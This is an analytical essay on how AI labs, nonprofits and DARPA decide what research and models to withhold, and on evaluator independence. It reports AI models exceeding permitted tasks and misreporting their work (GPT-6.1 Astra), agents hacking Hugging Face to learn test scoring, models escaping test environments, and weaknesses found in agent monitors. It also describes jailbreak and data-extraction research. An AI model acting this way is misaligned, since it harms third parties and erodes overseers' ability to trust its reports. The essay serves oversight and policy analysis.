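Companies also review papers that wouldn't help criminals or competitors. In 2020 Google normally wanted two weeks to review a manuscript before researchers sent it out. That year it added a "sensitive topics" review. Reuters, which had seen internal documents, reported that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. One manager told researchers who had written a paper on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

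Google explained in internal guidance that seemingly harmless projects could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. When one review covers all four, the motives behind an objection are hard to determine, because a lawyer, a publicist and an ethicist might all object to the same paragraph for different reasons.

The best-known dispute concerned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They argued that ever larger language models consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions, including an explanation of the decision, and said that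 if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the paper only a day before their deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologized that the episode had made some employees doubt their place at the company, and Dean said that Google was improving its review process.

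Incomplete citations are a fair complaint, but a conference's own reviewers can deal with them. Google's explanation would be more convincing if the company had also stopped papers that praised language models and left out the evidence against them. The paper came out in March 2021 and became famous, so the review failed to suppress its argument, though other employees may still have learned from the episode what not to write.

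Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its two main AI laboratories, later introduced longer delays. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that authors had to persuade several staff members to approve them. One employee said DeepMind had stopped research that showed Google's Gemini model as less capable or less safe than its rivals, and had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like retaliation against OpenAI.

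A person close to DeepMind denied that the laboratory blocked papers on security flaws, and said it publishes such work after giving the affected company time to fix them. DeepMind said that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish, and that it still produced hundreds of papers a year. These statements may all be true, but a laboratory that publishes hundreds of papers can still withhold the few that matter most to competitors.

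Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harm, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had to build solutions, since it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman said that the economic research was rigorous and that OpenAI had widened the team's scope.

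Kwon's answer is a reasonable description of a company's duties, but it's a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because governments and workers could use a forecast of job losses even if OpenAI had no remedy to offer.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed or departing employees, and outsiders do not know how many papers each company approved, altered or stopped. The accounts are good evidence that researchers felt pressure, but much weaker evidence of how often that pressure changed a result.

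### Approving a model, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Models go through a separate approval process, because the company is deciding whether to sell something that may act dangerously. OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his appointee then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and meet some other conditions.

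A second policy covers legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework can go further than the law and use its own definitions of catastrophic risk. The company therefore writes much of the standard it applies to itself.

In 2026 OpenAI moved more of its checks ahead of release. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test, and the company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" risk threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. OpenAI then added an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it before employees use it, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

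OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from September 3. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it first to businesses so they could fix their vulnerabilities. The model would help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing attack programs. Trusted users were to get wider access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

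The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and whether it honestly reported what it had done. The two failures are worse together, since a user who gets a false report may never learn that the model exceeded its instructions. Jain linked the problem to a commercial strength. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior.

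The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual event for software developers, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thought the cynical explanation, that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models were, was unlikely to be complete, because investors had recently reacted badly to talk of safety problems.

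Still, the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned. It is also unclear how strict the standard was. Jackson pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, carrying out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A rule that each model must do at least as well as the last one would prevent decline but could leave an unacceptable starting point in place.

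Jackson's main complaint was that OpenAI had made the decision alone. Jackson argued that a company with a strong commercial reason to release a model should not be the only judge of whether it is safe, and that a more reckless competitor might have decided differently. This seems right, since a good decision by one company doesn't protect the public from the others.

Anthropic has also held models back. It wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began releasing Claude once the gap with other public models had narrowed. This was real restraint, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime and took the lead in the market. In 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected users before it released Fable 5 to the public.

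### Models that companies keep for themselves

A company can still use a model internally after deciding not to release it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had internal models far more powerful than the public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future models internal permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

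A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, of the research institute GovAI, told reporters in September that companies may run these models with fewer protections than their customers get (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Testers have a sensible reason to switch off a model's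 refusals, because they want to know the worst it can do, but a good reason for switching off the monitoring is much harder to think of.

Both companies accept part of the criticism. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, had gone further, arguing that developers should have to document safety before they continue certain training runs on their most advanced models.

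When a company uses models it hasn't released, its motives are harder to infer from its releases. A company that withholds a model for safety but uses it every day keeps most of the advantage, including faster research on the next model, while its customers and competitors get nothing. Outsiders also can't look for faults in the model. If companies kept all their best models internal, the public would be safer from criminals using them but would know much less about what the companies themselves could do.

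### A nonprofit that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a donor-funded nonprofit that researches how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Although it had no product to protect, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

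MIRI's safety argument was that nobody can tell in advance where a theoretical insight will lead. Some ideas make a system more reliable without making it more powerful. Others are like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of programs that recognize pictures of cats, even though the theory alone can't do this. If MIRI's work was of the second kind, publishing it might help people build dangerous systems before anyone could control them.

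MIRI's other reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. Its researchers worked faster when they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to skeptics, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI compared this to startups that develop a product in secret. So even a charity with nothing to sell had mixed motives. Secrecy also spared it some awkward questions about its progress.

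MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, get useful criticism, work with outside researchers and persuade donors that its work deserved support.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the main undisclosed project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject was to blame. Some staff left. MIRI published some other work in 2020, including new mathematical models of agents, but warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

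MIRI's problem was not a lack of money. It spent just over $7.4 million in 2020 and received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, before a further grant of $563,000. Donors were apparently willing to fund work the public could not see, perhaps because they trusted the people doing it. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described the years from 2017 to 2020 as focused on engineering-heavy research, followed by several years of reorientation. It has since moved toward policy and public outreach.

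Outside critics might have found the flaw sooner, and MIRI had counted the loss of their advice as a drawback of secrecy. Still, it would be unfair to blame the failure on secrecy, since plenty of open research fails too. The benefit of secrecy is equally uncertain, because a project that failed may have produced little that was dangerous to publish. MIRI's description of the failure was also too general to help another group avoid the same approach.

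### How to tell the motives apart

Companies and nonprofits both have mixed motives, so it is more useful to look for behavior that only one motive would explain.

Sharing a model with defenders suggests a safety motive if the people who get access are the ones at risk. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners were academics who studied disinformation and extremism, and their agreement barred them from using the model commercially. The early release of GPT-6 Astra to businesses is more ambiguous because the defenders were also customers. Giving free access to volunteers who maintain widely used software, or to a competitor with a serious flaw to repair, would be better evidence.

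The condition for ending a delay is better evidence of its purpose than a time limit is. DeepMind's reported wait is six months, but that is also about how long a company might want to stay ahead, so the limit alone doesn't show whether the wait is for safety. A delay for safety should last until defenders have a patch, a detector or some other protection, even if competitors catch up first, while a delay for advantage should end when competitors catch up. Anthropic's delay with the first Claude is hard to classify this way because it ended when the gap with rivals had narrowed, but its stated purpose was to avoid speeding up the AI race.

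Published criteria help most when the company commits to them before it has a specific case to decide. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners did this in a small way by limiting refusals to safety grounds. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements when a rival is less careful weakens its commitment, because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to find that the condition applies. One defense of the clause is that a single company's restraint may achieve little if the danger is already public, but this is close to the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to set aside.

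How a company itself uses a model it withholds from customers may be the strongest evidence of its motive. Continuing to use the model internally is consistent with either concern about safety or a wish to keep a competitive advantage. Pausing the model's training or blocking employees from using it gives up some of that advantage. Gioino reported that OpenAI paused training twice in three months in 2026 after its agents escaped from test environments. Those pauses are better evidence of concern about safety than the decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra.

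The simplest evidence of why a company withholds papers would be a log of each paper it delayed or stopped, with the reason and the department that objected. If the company let an independent reviewer read the log, the reviewer would notice if the public relations department had objected to most of the papers withheld for "safety".

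## Red-teaming under military, company and outside funding

Whoever pays a red team usually chooses its target and often decides who may read the results. A defense agency worries that an enemy will defeat its equipment. A company worries that customers will misuse its model or that the model will go beyond its instructions. University researchers mostly choose their own targets, but they often lack the owner's permission to attack them.

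| Who pays | What the testers attack | Failure they fear | Who reads the full results | Who can order a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense agency | Image recognition, military vehicles, drones | An enemy deceives the system | Anyone in an open program, cleared staff in a secret one | The office that owns the system |
| Company | Its own models and safeguards | Misuse, or a model that deceives its users | Company staff | Company management |
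| Donors or governments, through outside evaluators | A company's models, monitoring and safety arguments | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | The evaluator and the company | Company management |
| Public grants, through universities | Models that anyone can use | Privacy leaks, bias, weak safeguards | Anyone who reads the paper | Company management |

Outside the military, only the company can order a repair, however many other people know about the fault.

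### An open DARPA program and a secret one

By 2014 researchers had shown that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make image-recognition software misidentify it. Others proposed defenses, but most were later defeated. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partially. The inventors had tested their own defenses, but with attacks that were too weak.

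In 2019 DARPA announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It funded theory about why AI systems are easy to fool, defenses against many kinds of deceptive input instead of one known attack, and realistic tests. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team. Researchers at the University of Maryland credited GARD for support in their papers.

In December 2021 DARPA announced that GARD's testing tools were free to everyone. Armory, from the contractor Two Six Technologies, lets researchers repeat the same test on different defenses. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which the company started before GARD and developed further with GARD funding, collects both attacks and defenses. A data set from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, holds more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns that can confuse software. Google contributed exercises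 in evaluating defenses properly. Bruce Draper, then GARD's program manager, compared the approach with cryptography, which had improved because its practitioners let others try to break their systems.

Anyone can read GARD's results, but nobody has to act on them. A carmaker can test its software with Armory or ignore it.

GARD did not establish how well such attacks would work on a real battlefield. Researchers had usually tested them in a laboratory, with full control of the pictures and complete knowledge of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for a later program, reports that the Pentagon has established procedures for testing ordinary cybersecurity but none for testing AI this way. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025)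 that soldiers deserve to know that their AI is secure. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the program's official summary, the targets are vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

SABER lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. The red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle in one, and to make drones fail their missions in the other. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and new ones in the other three. DARPA planned to start in November 2025, so on that schedule the drone exercise begins in December 2026.

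Three groups take part. DARPA's performers develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit. Other research teams, already working for DARPA or the government, supply the vehicles and drones. A government team plans the experiments, uses the toolkit and measures the damage. This team starts without passwords or a copy of the model, and DARPA varies how much the team knows.

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

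ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

where ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between zero and one, and the θ values are weights that DARPA sets for each exercise. The score should rise 10% above the baseline by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine.

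Suppose the three weights are each one third, and the first attack leaves a vehicle at 80% of its normal speed and takes half the maximum time and half the maximum cost. The sum in the formula is then 0.6, and the score is about 1.67. The team could reach its 40% target by doing more damage, or by cutting time and cost from 0.5 to about 0.24 each while still leaving the vehicle at 80% of its normal speed. Rewarding lower time and cost makes some sense, because a cheap, quick attack is a more realistic threat than an elaborate one.

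The red team earns no credit under this formula for making the vehicle safer. If the vehicle's owners repaired a weakness halfway through, P would rise and the red team's score would fall. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense". The red team will share feedback with the teams that own the systems, but improving them is outside the program.

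Other offices therefore have to act on SABER's findings. DARPA named three that it hoped would take over the results: the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an Army office that simulates threats, and US Cyber Command. The Director's office judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress, so an unwelcome result would naturally go there. In May 2025, two months after DARPA published the solicitation, the Secretary of Defense cut that office's staff by about half.

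The choice of Cyber Command suggests that the toolkit could also be used offensively, since the command conducts attacks as well as defending military networks. When a bidder asked whether SABER covered ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that it certainly did. Tools for testing American drones could also be used to disable foreign ones.

SABER is a Secret-level program, and everyone who attends an experiment needs a clearance. It falls outside the fundamental-research rule, so even a university subcontractor needs DARPA's approval before publishing. Publication could show an enemy how to stop an American vehicle or protect its own, which helps to explain the secrecy.

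A defense agency can therefore fund open or secret red-teaming, depending on what it wants from the project. GARD's defenses were more useful if many people tried to break them, while an attack that SABER develops may lose its value once the other side knows about it. Roughly, DARPA publishes general methods, including the many attacks in IBM's toolbox, and keeps working attacks on particular military systems secret.

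The comparison also supports the earlier warning about topics. DARPA would look about as open as a university in a survey that included GARD, and like an intelligence agency in one that included only SABER. But DARPA chose both topics, and in SABER it separated finding weaknesses from repairing them. As long as somebody else pays for the repairs, that separation is defensible in a short program with a limited budget.

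### What companies test before release

A company can give its testers the most complete access, including to versions of a model without safeguards. Its own red team may check whether the model helps with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, whether users can get around its refusals, and whether it deceives the people it works for. The results go to the same management that wants to sell the model, and management decides whether to fix it. That can work, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but outsiders have to trust that management would make the same choice if withholding a model would hurt the company more.

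Companies usually summarize the tests in a system card, a document they publish with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The name comes from model cards, short data sheets that Google researchers proposed in 2018. OpenAI published a system card for its DALL·E 2 image generator in 2022. Its card for GPT-4 a year later described how more than 50 outside experts had attacked the model in areas such as cybersecurity and chemistry. OpenAI conceded that most of them had similar educational and professional backgrounds, which may have affected what they looked for.

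A group within the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and found that it could not do so reliably. But the group did not have the final version of the model and could not train it further for the task, as someone misusing a stolen copy could. The group later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

A system card is useful even though the company writes it, because it commits the company to specific claims that others can try to disprove. But a reader can't tell from the card which tests the company ran and did not mention, or how many attempts it made before the model passed.

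Companies have also decided when to test their models and when to publish the results. In spring 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to users weeks before it published a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers sometimes had only days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. Tests that start a few days before launch can still find problems, but fixing them may mean delaying the launch.

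Some outside work now starts earlier and covers more than the model. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehavior. They found several new weaknesses, as METR had at Anthropic in March. Customers would not have discovered these weaknesses, because they don't see the monitoring.

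### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews parts of these reports, so it has to look for flaws in an argument as well as in a system, by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

METR published one such review in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, mainly because of information beyond Anthropic's evidence, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

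In October METR reviewed a larger claim, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first of the argument's eight parts is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The argument also covers how the models behaved in tests, what their training was likely to produce, and whether monitoring would catch them in time.

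In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

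METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is less reassuring than the agreement itself, because limited capability protects people only until a company trains a more capable model, which Anthropic is trying to do. Safeguards and good alignment could in principle protect people for longer. If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion may stop being true without any visible problem in Anthropic's tests.

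METR also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a sound reason for withholding them, since describing what a monitor misses could help somebody evade it. But if no outsider had read the full version, the public would have overestimated the monitoring.

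Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, but didn't change any conclusions. An unused veto can still make an evaluator cautious, although a review this critical suggests that it had little effect here.

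### Who controls an evaluator's report

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. A letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

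Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), however, cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

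Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, the two people told Reuters, but one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the evaluators it already knew determined their own methods and findings and decided what to publish. New firms are an exception, because Anthropic keeps a right to approve their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that its edits normally took out confidential details and that evaluators were free to mention any large cuts.

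These positions can be reconciled, since a company can let an evaluator reach its own conclusions and still remove the evidence for them. A person with knowledge of past dealings also told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The computing power used to train a model, for example, interests both competitors and people trying to predict what the next model will be able to do.

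METR's next assessment showed how the compromise works. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

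Anthropic explained the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim could serve either safety or competitive advantage, as could OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-4's details secret. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts who might interpret the evidence differently can't examine it.

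A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but was less favorable on one point. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, and Anthropic did not prevent it from saying so.

METR had much less access in October, when Anthropic redacted nothing, than in November, when it redacted a great deal. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of openness, because an evaluator with little access has little to reveal. The November arrangement is probably better for the public, since METR based its judgment on more evidence and readers know that something is missing. But readers must rely on METR's honesty and competence more than they would with an ordinary scientific paper.

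Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted terms of this kind when they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that companies use internally. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement is easy to provide and useful, because without it readers cannot tell a harmless cut from one that hides the main evidence. DARPA does not offer anything similar to people who publish under its restricted contracts.

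### When the test does the harm

During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

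Other organizations have made similar mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute left the internet connection on, as it normally did at the time but no longer does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

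Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had first announced three incidents, after a search of about 141,000 records of earlier tests that missed some. It found the fourth while assembling records to share with METR, then searched about 481 million records, drawn more widely, and found nothing as serious. Having to show the records to an outsider seems to have improved Anthropic's own search.

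A company, a government institute and a contractor were each responsible for at least one of these tests, so no type of funder can claim to be immune to accidents. A realistic test is more informative but also more dangerous if the model escapes. SABER's rules may offer some protection, since cleared staff run its attacks in person at fixed sites. But DARPA adopted those rules to protect secrets, and an accident in a Secret program might never become public.

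### University tests of commercial models

University researchers can usually test only what a company sells or gives away. They cannot see its training data or monitoring, and the company can change the model during their study. But they can choose a problem that the company would prefer to ignore, and their careers benefit from publishing what they find.

This freedom proved valuable in 2023. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 querying ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages memorized from its training data, some containing personal details. OpenAI's usual safety tests had not prevented this. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, a common period in computer security.

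Such work often breaks a company's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or extract data. The company can close the researcher's account, even automatically, without knowing that the user is a researcher. Reid Southen, a film artist, lost his Midjourney accounts after he showed that the image generator could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. A doctoral student whose account is closed halfway through a study may lose months of work.

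Lawsuits and prosecutions are less likely, but the possibility worries university lawyers. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access, and for years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted. A federal court held in 2020, in a case about academic research on discrimination, that it did not. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy fits a study of leaked data quite well, but it fits a study of whether a model gives worse advice to women less well, because such bias isn't obviously a security flaw.

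Copyright law also forbids bypassing certain technical protections. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behavior in AI models, and the Librarian of Congress refused. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' main obstacles were account bans and companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not remove.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, therefore asked the companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. The paper suggested that universities or another independent body could vouch for applicants, so that the company wouldn't decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and that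 people who lost access could appeal. More than 350 researchers, journalists and lawyers signed an open letter in support.

Companies already had programs that gave selected researchers early or free access. Longpre and colleagues objected that a company could choose friendly researchers, or withdraw access from those who embarrassed it. OpenAI responded to an early draft of their paper by extending its existing legal protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though the protection's exact scope remained unclear.

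A reasonable objection is that criminals will call themselves researchers. When somebody tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model, the company can't tell the motive from the attempt. Independent vetting in advance would help, but it would exclude talented amateurs. The legal promise is easier to defend because the company could still block an attack while it checked who was responsible, and the promise wouldn't protect anyone who used the results to cause harm. It also wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

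Most versions of the proposal require the researcher to tell the developer first. This gives the developer a head start on repairing the flaw, but it can also let a company delay an embarrassing paper, so a fixed deadline is important. Repairs are also less certain than with ordinary software. A company may be able to block the specific questions in a paper without fixing the underlying weakness, and then the 90 days protect users less than they seem to.

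Sometimes a researcher needs to warn several developers about the same flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used models that anyone could download to develop a way around safeguards, and found that it also worked on products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They warned the companies before publishing. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a center that would pass each report to every developer likely to be affected. Without such a center, a student who finds a widespread flaw has to work out whom to warn and can't be sure that anyone will read the message.

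### Who pays the outside evaluators

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR accepts no money from the leading AI companies. METR tells potential donors that it also refuses donations made by those companies' employees or at their direction. Philanthropists fund it instead. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so a lack of money is unlikely to make it accept bad terms.

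METR still depends on the companies for access to their models. It acknowledges that they have given it this access, along with free tokens (the units in which companies measure and sell use of a model). Other donors can provide money, but only Anthropic can provide access to its unreleased models. An evaluator that loses this access has much less to offer its donors.

Critics worry at least as much about personal ties. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and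 that it shares a research center with some of them. He argued that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

Companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have built these models are well suited to testing them. That explains the ties, as it would in most specialized fields, but it doesn't make them harmless. METR's reviews are some evidence of its independence, because it has repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But it also agreed each time that the overall risk was low. An honest evaluator might well have concluded this about the models of 2026, but so might one that was reluctant to upset its friends. METR's independence will face a harder test when it thinks a company should not release a model.

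Gyges' point about power is harder to answer. An accounting firm also takes money from the company it audits, but the law requires the audit, and regulators can punish a firm that approves false accounts. Most AI evaluations have neither safeguard. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency was good but depended on their goodwill.

Anthropic's other arrangements are formally less independent. In its October announcement, Anthropic set out criteria under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet The Next Web reported that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and that Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way. Accenture also has a large business helping clients use Claude. It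 is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but it has a reason not to tell clients that a product it recommends is unsafe.

Philanthropic funding can also create conflicts of interest. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI tests models and tracks the industry, and Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in Anthropic in 2021. A strict auditor would want to know about this connection, though it doesn't mean that he influences Epoch AI's results.

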